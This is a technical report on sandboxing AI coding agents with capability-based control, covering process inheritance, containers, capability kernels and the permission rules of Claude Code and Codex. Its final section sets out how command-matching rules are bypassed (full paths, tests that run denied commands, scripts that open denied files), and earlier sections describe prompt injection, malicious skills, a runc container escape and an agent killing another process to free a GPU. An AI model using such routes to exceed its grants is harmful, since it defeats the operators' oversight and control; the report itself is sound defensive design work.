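# Capability-based control of the processes AI agents start and the resources their containers share

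## Agents, processes, containers and the two meanings of "capability"

An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) uses this wording, which comes from the programmer Simon Willison, in its security analysis. One such tool is the shell, a program that reads typed commands and runs them. An agent uses the shell to start processes, which are running instances of programs such as package installers, compilers and test suites. These processes open files, use the network and occupy devices, often on a machine that other agents are also using. Operators therefore put agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the processes inside it can reach.

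Capability-based control is one way to set those limits. Each process receives references to the things its job needs, and it cannot access anything it has no reference to. The idea dates from the 1960s. Linux uses "capability" for something quite different, so a sandbox "with capabilities" may have either kind.

### One tool call, from request to exit

When a coding agent runs a project's tests, the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its input, here the shell tool and the command `pytest tests/`. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the request. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the documentation for the Claude models' shell tool, includes a small sample harness. It keeps one `bash` process running, writes each command to that process's input, and reads the output up to a marker line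 that `bash` prints at the end. The harness returns the output to the model as a tool result, and the model either requests another command or answers in text. OpenAI's *Local shell* describes the same loop and warns developers to sandbox execution or filter commands strictly.

`bash` now holds a line of text. It finds a file called `pytest` in the directories on its search path and starts it in two steps. First it calls `fork`, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, makes a near-exact copy of the calling process. The manual page *fork(2)* lists the exceptions, which are mostly bookkeeping. For example, the child has its own process number, and its processor-time counters start from zero. The child then calls `execve` ("exec" for short), which replaces the copied program with another. The process stays the same and only the program inside it changes, so the manual page *execve(2)*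 calls it "highly misleading" to describe exec as starting a new process, as programmers often do.

On many machines, `pytest` is a text file whose first line names the Python interpreter. To run it, the kernel loads Python and passes it the script's path. A rule that allows `pytest` by name and a rule that checks the program the kernel finally loaded therefore apply to two different files.

While the tests run, Python may start other processes (a compiler, a `git` command, a local server), each through the same pair of calls. A process and all its descendants make up a process tree. When Python finishes, it exits with a number, by convention zero for success, and `bash` collects the number and waits for the next command. Python's descendants may still be running at that point. Anthropic's sample harness puts the shell in its own process group so that a timeout can kill the shell and the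 processes it started, but a descendant that has moved to another group survives.

Harnesses also differ in how long they keep a shell process running. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, runs every command in a separate process, and a variable set in one command is gone in the next. A foreground command that reaches its timeout, two minutes by default, usually moves to the background and keeps running. A permission tied to the shell process would therefore last a whole session under the sample harness but a single command under Claude Code. In either case, some process may still be using the permission after the model has started doing something else.

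### What the child inherits

Four inherited things matter most for control. One is the file descriptor, a small number a process uses to refer to a file, device or connection that it already has open. The table draws on the two manual pages above, on *credentials(7)* for user accounts, and on *exec(3p)* for the POSIX standard's version of exec.

| | At fork | At exec |
|---|---|---|
| User account | The child gets copies of the parent's user and group IDs | The real IDs stay. The effective ID changes if the program file carries the set-user-ID bit |
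| Open files | The child gets copies of all the parent's file descriptors | They stay open, except those with a close-on-exec mark |
| Environment variables | Copied with the rest of the parent's memory | The caller supplies a list; several standard forms of exec pass on the caller's own |
| Working directory | Same as the parent's | Unchanged |

Processes inherit all of this by default. If someone starts a harness with an API key in its environment, `bash`, the test run and anything a test starts will also have the key, unless a program along the way removes it.

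The set-user-ID bit does the opposite by letting a child process gain power that its parent lacked, which is how `sudo` works. The kernel ignores the bit when a process has set the `no_new_privs` attribute, which is why many sandboxes set that attribute.

### Namespaces, control groups and the shared kernel

A container is a set of ordinary Linux processes. The kernel restricts what they can see of the machine and limits how much of its resources they can use. Namespaces restrict what the processes can see. There are eight types, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), including namespaces for process numbers (so the container sees only its own processes), mounted file systems, network interfaces and user IDs. The user ID namespace lets a process be root inside the container but an unprivileged user outside it.

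Control groups, or cgroups, limit the resources that processes can use. The kernel arranges processes in a tree of groups and can limit the memory, processor time and number of processes for each group and the groups below it. A child process starts in its parent's group, so a limit on the group also covers everything the child starts. Once a group reaches its process limit, `pids.max`, the next `fork` fails. Cgroups don't control which files or services a process uses, except that they can restrict which device files a group may open.

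A container runtime such as runc sets all this up before the container's first program starts. It does not provide a second kernel, so processes in every container on the machine make system calls, the requests through which programs obtain anything from the kernel, to the same Linux kernel. A bug in the code that handles one permitted call can undo the separation. gVisor addresses this with a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of the container's calls itself. A microVM goes further. It is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, behind a boundary that the processor enforces. That boundary can make sharing harder. Firecracker, a program for running very small microVMs, deliberately leaves out direct access to a physical GPU, while Cloud Hypervisor, which targets heavier workloads, supports it.

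All of these boundaries, strong or weak, surround the sandbox as a whole. They separate the installer, the compiler and the tests from the host, but not from each other.

### A capability in the sense of 1966

The textbook chapter *Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for a hypothetical supervisor, the controlling part of an operating system that runs many programs at once. Each computation had a list. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory or an input-output function, and recorded which actions the computation could perform on it. A program used an object by giving the position of its entry. It could not write entries itself, and giving a position with no entry produced only an error.

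A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it.

Most systems store permissions with the resource instead of the program. A resource's access list records who may use it, as a Linux file records what its owner, its group and everyone else may do. Both schemes can be drawn as the same table, with a row for each program and a column for each resource. Access lists are the columns and capability lists are the rows. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) point out in *Capability Myths Demolished* that this table is a snapshot, and that the schemes differ once programs start, stop and pass rights to one another. They call it the Equivalence Myth that the two hold the same information and differ only in how they store it, as many textbook readers have concluded from the table. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence,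 and confused deputy attacks*, later proved in a formal programming language that the two are fundamentally different.

For agents, the most important difference is how finely each scheme can distinguish programs. An access list has to name its subjects. Because processes start and exit constantly, in practice the list names user accounts, and every process under an account counts as the same subject. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects. Linux has since gained mechanisms, such as Landlock, that restrict one process and its descendants. File permissions still work by account, however, so they give `bash`, the test run and a hostile script inside a downloaded package the same access when all three run under one account.

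A Linux file descriptor is close to a capability. It refers to one open object, allows reading, writing or both, and cannot be obtained by guessing a number. CVE-2024-21626, a flaw in the container runtime runc disclosed in January 2024, shows how much authority a descriptor can carry. runc failed to close a descriptor before handing control to the container, and a process inside could use it to reach the host's files. As shayon.dev notes, the mount namespace was intact throughout. The container could not see the host's file system, but the leaked descriptor gave it a reference into that file system.

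Miller and colleagues describe file descriptors as "nearly, but not quite" equivalent to capabilities. Processes can pass them to each other over a local socket, but an access list controls who can connect to that socket. A more obvious shortfall is that a Linux process without a descriptor can usually get one by calling `open` with a file name, which the kernel grants based on the process's account.

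### Linux capabilities

In traditional Unix, the root user's processes skipped every permission check in the kernel, while all other processes were subject to them. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's powers into units called capabilities, which an administrator can switch on and off separately. The manual page *capabilities(7)* lists 41 of them. For example, `CAP_KILL` allows a process to send signals to any other process, and `CAP_CHOWN` allows it to change the owner of any file.

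As the word "any" in those descriptions indicates, a Linux capability names a type of operation and no particular object. A process with `CAP_CHOWN` is exempt from a check, even for files created after it received the capability. Miller and colleagues conclude that Linux capabilities cannot on their own support a system in which each program holds only what it needs, because the set of capabilities is fixed while new files and processes appear all the time. Some capabilities are also very broad. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers mounting file systems, joining namespaces, changing device rules and dozens of other operations, so many that the manual page suggests the name "the new root".

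Removing Linux capabilities from an agent's container is still worthwhile because it closes off many routes to the host. But even if the container has no Linux capabilities left, its processes can still read every file that their user account can read, which is enough for an attacker to steal a key or leak a source tree.

### Four terms, and a compiler that overwrote the bills

Ambient authority is power that a process has because of the account or place it runs in, without presenting any specific grant. If an agent runs `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, the user's private key appears in the output. Nobody gave `cat` the key. The file belongs to the account, `cat` runs under the account, and that settles it. (The manual page on Linux capabilities also describes an "ambient set", meaning the units that survive an exec of an ordinary program. It is a separate notion.)

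Least privilege is the principle that each program should hold only the permissions its job needs. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a small launcher that opens one file for debugging output and passes the open descriptor to a compiler. The compiler can then write its output there without needing the right to open files by name.

Attenuation means passing on a weaker version of a permission one holds. For example, a harness that may read and write a settings file could open it read-only and pass the descriptor to a test run, which could not write through it. But on ordinary Linux, a test run under the same account can open the same file again by name for writing. Attenuation therefore limits a process only to the extent that someone has also removed its ambient authority.

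The term "confused deputy" comes from a story that Hardy (1988) describes as nearly true in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, had a compiler that kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory. To let it write there, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in that directory. Users could also tell the compiler where to put optional debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler's licence covered that file, so the system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

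The compiler wrote the output where the user asked, and it was correct until it received the licence, so it is hard to identify a faulty line of code. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler failed because it ran with authority from both the company and the user and had no way to specify which to use for each file. The staff tried adding a system call to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would have to supply another for the destination. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to supply.

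An agent with a shell is a similar deputy. It has the authority of the account, and it takes file names and commands from its user, source code, web pages and error messages. Capabilities would remove Tymshare's version of the problem, where someone could supply a file name and have the deputy use its own authority to write to that file. But if an agent properly holds the right to write to two files, a misleading comment in the source code can still lead it to write to the wrong one. A capability system can at most ensure that the process involved holds few capabilities worth misusing.

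### What can go wrong

The simplest threat is a mistaken command, such as one that deletes the wrong directory or starts a build that uses all the memory. shayon.dev discusses this case for programmers' own laptops, where the worry is an agent that is "mostly helpful but occasionally careless or confused".

Injected instructions are text that the model reads as data, for example in a README file or a bug report, and then follows. Pirch and colleagues examined four general-purpose agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. All four also ran the code that checked file access with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. The researchers left out coding agents because they considered those agents' environments more tightly controlled, so the results suggest a risk for coding agents but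 don't measure it.

Installing an untrusted package can run its publisher's code without any further action by the model, and that code inherits everything in the table above. Pirch and colleagues report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious "skills", which are add-ons for agents that can include their own programs.

Lastly, an agent may exceed what anyone allowed while pursuing a legitimate task. For example, if its tests fail because the GPU is full, it may look for a way to kill the process using it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCgroup*, recorded Claude Code on software-repair tasks with two models. It ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 28 of 33 tasks with one model and 108 of 111 with the other, and the longest streak was 56. Repeating a test breaks no rule, but it would be unwise to assume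 that an agent gives up after one refusal, and a control that fails only occasionally may face many attempts.

The kernel cannot distinguish these cases, because a careless `rm` and a malicious one make the same system call. Pirch and colleagues propose treating the model as an untrusted actor whose every action passes through a mediator, as operating systems have long treated users. This report likewise treats the model and every process descended from its shell as untrusted, whatever the cause of the model's bad behaviour. The kernel, the container runtime and any supervising process outside the sandbox must be trustworthy, because they enforce the rules.

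### Two agents, one GPU

A coding agent works on a Python project in a container. It installs the project's dependencies, builds a compiled extension, and runs the tests on the machine's GPU. A second agent works on an unrelated project in another container. It uses the same GPU and the same package cache, a directory that both containers mount so that each can reuse packages the other has downloaded.

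| Step | Processes | What they need | What they have no use for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | `pip`, packages' own install scripts | Network access to the package registry, write access to the cache | The GPU, the user's keys |
| Build | Compiler, linker | Read access to source code and installed packages, write access to a build directory | The network, the GPU |
| Test | Python, test helpers | Read access to the build, a scratch directory, the GPU | The network, write access to the cache |

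The mix of work is realistic. Zheng and colleagues found that running tests took 73.3 percent of shell command time with one model and 44.5 percent with the other, and that installing packages took roughly a tenth. The shared GPU and cache are additions to what they measured.

In an ordinary container, all three steps can use everything in the third column, along with whatever else the account can reach. An install script can open the GPU. A test can alter a cached package, which the second agent may later install and run. Giving each step its own container would help, but it is slow. Zheng and colleagues found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48 percent of a task's total time. Most of that came from the way Podman, a container tool, remaps file ownership in large images, so other set-ups may well be faster. Separate containers also would not determine who may write to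 the cache or how two agents divide a GPU. Any sandbox of this type must therefore determine which processes the agent may start and which shared resources each of them may use.

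## Process creation and resource allocation in capability-based operating systems

On Linux, a process starts with its parent's authority, and someone has to remove any it should not have. In a strict capability system, a new process starts with no authority, and its creator gives it each capability it needs. It can use memory and processor time only if it holds capabilities for them. Agents mostly run on Linux, which does neither, but comparing a looser system with a strict one shows exactly what the looser one leaves out. FreeBSD, an ordinary Unix system, has adopted much of the design.

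### Fork copies authority by default

*A fork() in the road* (Baumann, Appavoo and colleagues, 2019) argues that operating systems should abandon `fork`. The first version of `fork` in Unix took 27 lines of assembly code, and Unix co-designer Dennis Ritchie later suggested that it probably existed mainly because it was easy to add without changing much else.

They object on security grounds that the programmer must remember everything to take away from the child: close the descriptors, wipe secrets from memory, and separate the namespaces. They conclude that inheritance by default violates least privilege. It also makes mistakes hard to notice. If a programmer forgets to remove something, the child works normally but has extra authority, as happened with the descriptor that runc left open. If the child received only what the programmer gave it, a forgotten item would make it fail, and somebody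 would fix the mistake.

Removing all the state a child process inherits is also hard. The POSIX standard lists 25 special cases in how a child inherits its parent's state. A process that is using a GPU cannot safely fork, because the operating system cannot duplicate the state on the device. This would affect a test run that opens the GPU and then forks helper processes.

The main advantage of `fork` is that the child can use ordinary system calls to reduce its own permissions before it calls exec to load the new program. Many Linux sandboxes rely on this. Baumann and colleagues accept that `fork` is convenient for a small, single-threaded program that needs fine control over its children but not strong isolation from them, which they sum up as "a shell". An agent's `bash` fits that description, except that it does need strong isolation from its children.

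### Starting a process from a list

The usual alternative to `fork` is a spawn call, which creates a process and loads its program in one operation. With `posix_spawn`, the caller lists actions, such as closing one descriptor or opening another, and the system applies them to the child. Baumann and colleagues measured `posix_spawn` at about half a millisecond regardless of the parent's size, while `fork` followed by `exec` took longer as the parent grew. At the time, `posix_spawn` could not move the child to an isolated namespace.

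But `posix_spawn` still passes on open files by default, as `fork` and exec do. Apple's version has a flag that reverses this, so the child receives only the descriptors the caller lists. Windows lets the caller of `CreateProcess` list the handles, its equivalent of descriptors, that the child will inherit. Linux's lower-level call, `clone`, has a separate flag for each type of resource, but as Baumann and colleagues point out, each flag only determines whether the child shares the parent's resource or gets a copy, so the caller cannot use these flags to withhold it.

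Even a perfect list determines only what the child holds at the start, because ambient authority lets it then open other files by name. The strict form therefore needs a second rule, that a process can turn a name into a reference only if it already holds something that entitles it to.

### Capsicum's capability mode

Capsicum adds that second rule to FreeBSD. Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Capsicum*, describe a system call, `cap_enter`, that puts a process into capability mode. From then on, the kernel denies the process access to global namespaces, meaning sets of names that any process can use. They identify eleven in FreeBSD, including file paths, process numbers and network addresses. Every descendant starts in the same mode, and no call leaves it. (Landlock on Linux also passes restrictions to descendants.)

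A process in capability mode can still open files relative to a directory it holds. If descriptor 4 refers to `/lib`, the process can open `libc.so.7` relative to descriptor 4, but not `../etc/passwd` or `/etc/passwd`. The 2010 design rejected every path containing `..`, even one that would have ended up back inside the directory, because of a race in which two cooperating sandboxes could move directories during a lookup and escape from the part of the tree they had received. Two containers that share a writable package cache could attempt the same thing.

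Capsicum also gives descriptors finer rights than ordinary Unix does. On ordinary Unix, a process with a read-only descriptor can still call `fchmod` on it to change the file's permissions. Capsicum originally wrapped a descriptor in a new object with a mask of about 60 possible rights. A later overhaul, recorded in the source history of FreeBSD's *cap_enter.2*, removed the wrapper and gave every descriptor its own set of rights. According to FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)*, a process can reduce those rights but never expand them, and a file opened through a directory descriptor inherits the directory's rights. A harness could therefore give a test run a read-only directory descriptor, and everything it opened through that descriptor would also be read-only.

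Starting a program in a sandbox took some care, because `fork` returns a process number and exec normally takes a path, and both are global names. In the 2010 prototype, a library called libcapsicum did the work:

1. The application lists the descriptors that the sandbox should receive.
2. The library creates a child process and closes every descriptor that is not on the list.
3. The child calls `fexecve`, which takes an open descriptor for the program file instead of a path. This also replaces the old memory, along with any secrets in it.
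4. A special linker loads the shared libraries through directory descriptors that the library supplied.

The fourth step exists because a program file normally contains the path of its linker, which the kernel would otherwise look up by name. The sandbox also gets a socket through which the application can send it more descriptors later.

FreeBSD's later list of calls allowed in capability mode includes both `fork` and `fexecve`. According to the comment beside `fork`, some applications prefer it even though it returns process numbers. A sandboxed process can therefore create children, but it can execute only program files for which it has or can obtain a descriptor. `fork` still copies whatever the parent holds. FreeBSD's *CAP_ENTER(2)* warns programmers to consider inherited memory and other process properties as well as descriptors.

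Sandboxing adds little to a program's running time. Watson and colleagues found that it added a constant 2.4 milliseconds to the compression program `gzip`. Adapting programs takes more effort. `gzip` needed 409 extra lines, about 16 percent of its source. `tcpdump`, which prints network traffic, needed only two lines to enter capability mode, but its host-name lookups then failed because the library that performs them opened a configuration file later than expected.

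The main obstacle for agents is that `pip`, compilers and `pytest` open files by name throughout a run, and nobody can rewrite every program an agent might install. Watson and colleagues mention a possible workaround in which a shell keeps the user's ordinary authority, opens the files itself and runs each command of a pipeline in a separate sandbox. They expected some programs to need almost no change under this scheme, but only when used purely in a pipeline.

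### Process descriptors and Linux pidfds

Any program can guess a process number, and the kernel may reassign the number to an unrelated process after the first one exits, so a late `kill` can signal the wrong process. Capsicum's `pdfork` therefore returns a process descriptor, which refers to one particular child.

FreeBSD's *PDFORK(2)* gives the current rules for process descriptors. A descriptor's holder can wait for the child process or send it a signal. Signalling through the descriptor requires a specific right, so a supervisor could give a monitoring program a descriptor that lets it watch the child but not kill it. When the last reference to the descriptor closes, the kernel kills the child. A parent can prevent this with a flag, but FreeBSD forbids the flag in capability mode. The kernel does not reuse the child's process ID until the descriptor closes.

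If the harness crashes, its child dies too, but the rest of the process tree may survive. A grandchild dies with the child only if the child created it with `pdfork` and held the last reference. A grandchild created with plain `fork` keeps running. Watson and colleagues note that processes holding descriptors for each other in a cycle do not terminate either.

Linux gained a similar object, the pidfd, in 2019. It is also a file descriptor that refers to one process, so a signal sent through it cannot reach a later process with the same process ID. A program can use it to wait for the process to exit and can pass it to another program over a local socket.

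A pidfd resembles a capability only in how it names a process. Any process can get a pidfd by calling `pidfd_open` with a process number it can see. When a program uses a pidfd to send a signal, the kernel checks the sender's account and Linux capabilities, much as it does for `kill`. Receiving a pidfd therefore doesn't give a program the right to signal the process, and a program that already has that right can use it without a pidfd. Closing an ordinary pidfd leaves the process running. A pidfd prevents a program from killing the wrong process by accident, but it doesn't stop an agent from deliberately killing another process under the same account, such as one occupying the GPU.

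### Zircon: creating a process requires a job

Zircon, the kernel of Google's Fuchsia operating system, has no `fork`. Programs refer to kernel objects through handles, and each handle carries a set of rights. Jobs contain processes and other jobs. To create a process, a program must present a handle to a job that carries the right to manage processes in that job. The new process has no handles and nothing in its memory. Its creator loads the program, creates the first thread, and starts the process by passing it a single handle. That handle is usually one end of a message channel, and the creator sends any further handles through the channel.

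Jobs form a tree, and killing a job kills every process and job below it. A process cannot leave its job, so killing the job also kills descendants that would escape a Unix process group.

The creator of a job can also set a policy on it while the job is still empty. One policy prevents processes in the job from creating other processes. If one tries, the kernel returns an error or, with a stricter setting, kills the caller. Descendant jobs inherit the policy and cannot relax it unless the parent's policy allows that.

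The policy applies even if the caller holds a valid handle to another job, so it restricts who may make the call in addition to the capability check. It cannot allow a compiler while blocking a cryptocurrency miner. Fuchsia provides more selective control through a separate launcher service. By default, an ordinary component cannot create processes directly, but it can ask the launcher to create them if it has been given access to that service. The same arrangement would suit an agent that needs a few kinds of subprocess. The agent's own job would forbid new processes, and a launcher outside the job would start the permitted programs. The launcher would have to prevent the agent from misusing the launcher's authority, which is easier to ensure in a small program than in a whole shell.

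### KeyKOS: buying storage and processor time

A process that holds no file or network capabilities can still exhaust the machine by filling memory or looping forever, unless the system also requires capabilities for memory and processor time.

KeyKOS treated them that way in the 1980s. Its architect was Norman Hardy, who told the story of the confused compiler, and the system began at Tymshare, where the story took place. Capabilities in KeyKOS are called keys. To get a page of storage, a program must hold a key to a space bank and request the page from it. With that key, the program can also create a smaller bank under the first, set a limit on it, and give away a key to it. Destroying the smaller bank recovers all the storage it has issued, no matter which programs hold keys to that storage.

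Meters do the same for processor time. A process runs only while it has a key to a meter with time left on it, and each meter draws on another above it. If a meter runs out, everything that depends on it stops until a separate program, the meter's keeper, decides what to do. A program that requests a new instance of another supplies the space bank and the meter. The new process uses the requester's resources, so starting more processes does not increase the total.

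### seL4: one allocation in numbers

seL4 is a small modern kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. After start-up, the kernel allocates no memory on its own initiative. It gives all free memory to the first process as capabilities for untyped memory, meaning blocks with no purpose yet. Whoever holds such a capability can split the block or turn parts of it into pages, threads, page tables and other kernel objects. Even the kernel's records about a process come out of memory that someone supplied for it.

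Suppose that a trusted manager holds 16 MiB of untyped memory. It splits this into four blocks of 4 MiB and gives the process that runs a build a copy of the capability for one block. The build uses its 4,096 KiB as follows:

| Use | Size | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Untyped block for a helper process | 1,024 KiB | 3,072 KiB |
| The build's own kernel objects | 64 KiB | 3,008 KiB |
| 752 pages of 4 KiB | 3,008 KiB | 0 |

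A request for a 753rd page fails. The helper can divide its 1,024 KiB among any number of processes, but the total for the build and all its descendants stays at 4 MiB, and the other three blocks are untouched. The manager has kept its own capability for the block. If it revokes everything derived from that capability, the kernel deletes the build's pages, its threads and all the helper's objects, and the manager can use the 4 MiB again.

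Earlier versions of seL4 had no comparable control over time and scheduled threads mainly by priority. In *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, Lyons and colleagues (2018) added an object called a scheduling context, which holds a budget and a period. With a budget of 20 milliseconds and a period of 100 milliseconds, the build's thread can use at most 20 percent of one processor core. Once it has used its 20 milliseconds, it waits for the budget to refill. A scheduling context serves one thread at a time, so the helper needs its own, say with 5 milliseconds in every 100. The build could create an empty context from its own memory, but adding time to it requires a separate control capability, which the manager keeps. A server handling a client's request can run on the client's context, so the time it uses comes out of the client's budget.

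The manager cannot give the same free 4 MiB of memory to two processes for their separate use, but it can overcommit processor time by issuing thirteen scheduling contexts of 10 percent each on one core, because the kernel does not check the total. A scheduling context limits processor time, and it guarantees a share only if the manager keeps the total within the core's capacity and sets the priorities to match.

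### Five tests for a grant

The properties that these systems have in common can be put as questions about any grant, including a container setting or a Kubernetes object:

- Is it explicit? Someone named this resource for this process, and the process did not get it merely by running under an account or having a certain parent.
- Is it unforgeable? The process cannot make the reference itself or obtain it by guessing a name or number.
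- Is it attenuable? The holder can pass on a weaker version, and the recipient cannot strengthen it.
- Is it delegable? The holder can give it to another process, and the right goes with it.
- Is it revocable? Someone can withdraw it after the process has started using it.

| | Capsicum descriptor, in capability mode | Linux pidfd | Zircon handle | seL4 capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Yes, apart from what `fork` copies | No, any process can open one by number | Yes | Yes |
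| Unforgeable | Yes | The reference is, but it carries no right to signal | Yes | Yes |
| Attenuable | Yes, by reducing rights | No | Yes, by duplicating with fewer rights | Yes, by reducing rights or splitting memory |
| Delegable | Yes | The reference passes, the right does not | Yes, if the handle has the transfer right | Yes, over a channel that permits it |
| Revocable | Not once another process has a copy | No | Not once another process has it | Yes, including everything derived from it |

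Of the features compared, revocation has the weakest support. FreeBSD and Zircon can kill the process that holds a reference, but neither has a general way to take the reference back and leave the process running, which an agent in the middle of a task would need. Capabilities can be made revocable, however, and Miller and colleagues call the belief that they can't a myth. In their solution, the owner hands out a reference to a small intermediary that forwards requests to the real object, and later disables the intermediary. This works for requests that can tolerate the extra step, but it is poorly suited to direct access to a GPU's memory.

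Delegability is useful even for an untrusted agent, because a process that cannot delegate a narrow right to a child must either do the work itself with all its authority or let the child share that authority.

### A formal model for agent skills

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies these ideas to agents' add-on skills. Its tool, SkillFortify, reads a skill before anyone installs it. In the model, a capability is a pair (*r*, *ℓ*). The resource *r* is one of eight types, including file system, network and shell. The level *ℓ* is NONE, READ, WRITE or ADMIN, in rising order.

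The skill's author declares a level *D*(*r*) for each resource. The tool works out *I*(*r*), the highest level that any operation in the skill appears to need, and reports a violation wherever *I*(*r*) exceeds *D*(*r*). If one skill delegates to another, the second may have at most the first one's level for each resource, so authority cannot grow along a chain of delegation.

The confinement theorem states that if the tool finds no violation, no operation in the skill's code needs more than the declared level. The proof follows from the definition of *I*(*r*), which is at least as high as the level of every operation on *r* that the tool has identified. If *I*(*r*) is no higher than *D*(*r*), then neither is any of those operations. The hard part is identifying every operation and giving it the right level, which the tool does by looking for patterns such as web addresses, shell commands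 and words for file operations. Bhardwaj says that the guarantee covers only the behaviour the model describes, and that a skill which fetches its malicious code at run time can escape the analysis. On a constructed benchmark, the tool missed 20 of 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms on 270 harmless ones. Many of the missed skills had deceptive or colliding names, which the tool could not have recognised from the skill's own content.

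A second theorem states that a skill stays within its declared set at run time if the sandbox has no ambient authority, capabilities are unforgeable, and the sandbox checks every action. A typical Linux container does not meet these conditions because it has ambient authority. Bhardwaj presents the sandbox as a future design, and the first version of SkillFortify does not include one.

A more basic problem for an agent with a shell is that the model treats running any command as a single permission, WRITE on the shell. A skill that declares this permission may run `pytest`, and the text the tool reads need not mention what `pytest` and its children then do to files or the network. The pairs also name types of resource rather than particular objects, so permission to read "filesystem" covers both the project and the private key. In that respect they are closer to Linux capabilities than to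 Dennis and Van Horn's. Grants are explicit and attenuable in the design, but their unforgeability depends on a sandbox that has not been built. The sandbox design defines three operations on sets of capabilities, which compare permissions but do not withdraw them.

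## Permission rules that match the text of a command

Bhardwaj's model has a single permission for running any command, but coding agents' harnesses distinguish between commands. A harness compares the text of each shell command with a list of patterns and then runs the command, refuses it or asks a person.

### Rules in Claude Code

A rule in Claude Code names a tool and can add a pattern in parentheses. `Bash(git log *)` matches shell commands that begin with `git log`, and the `*` stands for any text, including spaces. A pattern with no `*` matches one exact command.

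Each rule allows the commands it matches, denies them, or makes Claude Code ask the user first. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches, even if a later one is more specific. If a user denies `aws *` and allows `aws s3 ls`, Claude Code still refuses `aws s3 ls`, so an allow rule cannot make an exception to a deny rule.

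Suppose the agent working on the Python project has three rules: allow `pytest *`, ask about `pip install *`, and deny `git push *`. Under the documented behaviour, Claude Code would treat these commands as follows:

| Command | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `cd extension && pytest tests/` | Runs | Claude Code checks the two parts separately and counts `cd` within the project as read-only |
| `timeout 60 pytest tests/` | Runs | It removes `timeout` and a few similar wrappers before matching |
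| `pytest tests/ && pip install numpy` | Asks | One part matches an ask rule |
| `pytest tests/ && git push` | Refuses | One part matches a deny rule, so neither part runs |

Claude Code runs a compound command without a prompt only if every part qualifies, and it blocks the whole command if any part is denied, even a part inside a loop. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, deny rules still match it, but allow rules match only if the variable is on a list of safe ones.

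A permission can outlast the task the user granted it for. If the user answers a prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in the repository.

### Rules in Codex

OpenAI's *Rules* describes the equivalent for Codex, the company's coding agent, and calls the feature experimental. Codex compares lists of arguments instead of raw text. The pattern `["gh", "pr", "view"]` matches any command that starts with those three words, but not one with an option between `pr` and `view`. A rule can include examples that should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the rule. Each rule's decision is allow, prompt or forbidden, and if several rules match, Codex applies the strictest decision.

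An allow rule removes a stronger protection in Codex than in Claude Code. In Claude Code it skips a prompt, while in Codex it lets the matching command run outside the sandbox.

Codex also splits fewer compound commands, and only when the script consists of plain words joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats it as one call to `bash` with the whole script as an argument. Rules for commands inside the script then don't match. This is the cautious result for an allow rule, but when a forbidden rule doesn't match, whether the command runs depends on the sandbox and the approval settings.

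### What the rules do well

OpenAI (2026) uses these rules internally so that Codex does not treat every shell command as equally safe. One published example allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect a Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines that run containers). The rule includes a one-line reason for allowing them. A colleague can review such a rule without knowing how the operating system enforces restrictions.

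The rule also distinguishes `kubectl get`, which reads the state of a cluster, from `kubectl delete`, which removes objects from it. A lower-level control, such as a sandbox that restricts files and network addresses, would treat them alike because both start the same program and connect to the same server.

An agent that makes an ordinary mistake has no reason to disguise the command, so a rule written for the usual form will probably catch it. A person can then stop the command at the prompt and tell the model why. In its default mode, Claude Code also prompts for approval before any removal command it recognises as deleting the working directory, even if an allow rule matches. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* calls this check "a permission gate, not a sandbox".

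Permission prompts only work if people read them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Python can run any code, so this rule lets the agent do almost anything outside the sandbox. Other users approved commands they did not fully understand, because they lacked expertise or were tired of prompts. Codex can now send these requests to a separate reviewing agent instead of a person. By April 2026, that mode accounted for most of the tokens used by the Codex desktop app at OpenAI.

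### Why the text is a poor guide to the effect

An agent can start the same program in many ways. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The rule does not match if the agent gives the program's full path, for example. Rules about arguments are fragile too. A pattern meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses fails if the command puts an option before the address or the server redirects the request to another site.

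Even a rule that matches the program perfectly does not control what the program does. `pytest tests/` runs whatever code is in `tests/`, which the agent may have written a minute earlier. If a test starts `git push`, the request goes from Python to the kernel and the harness cannot check it, so a rule that denies `git push` has no effect. File rules have the same limit. A rule against reading a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. An agent that is allowed to edit the tests and run `pytest` can therefore do anything that the account, the container and any sandbox permit.

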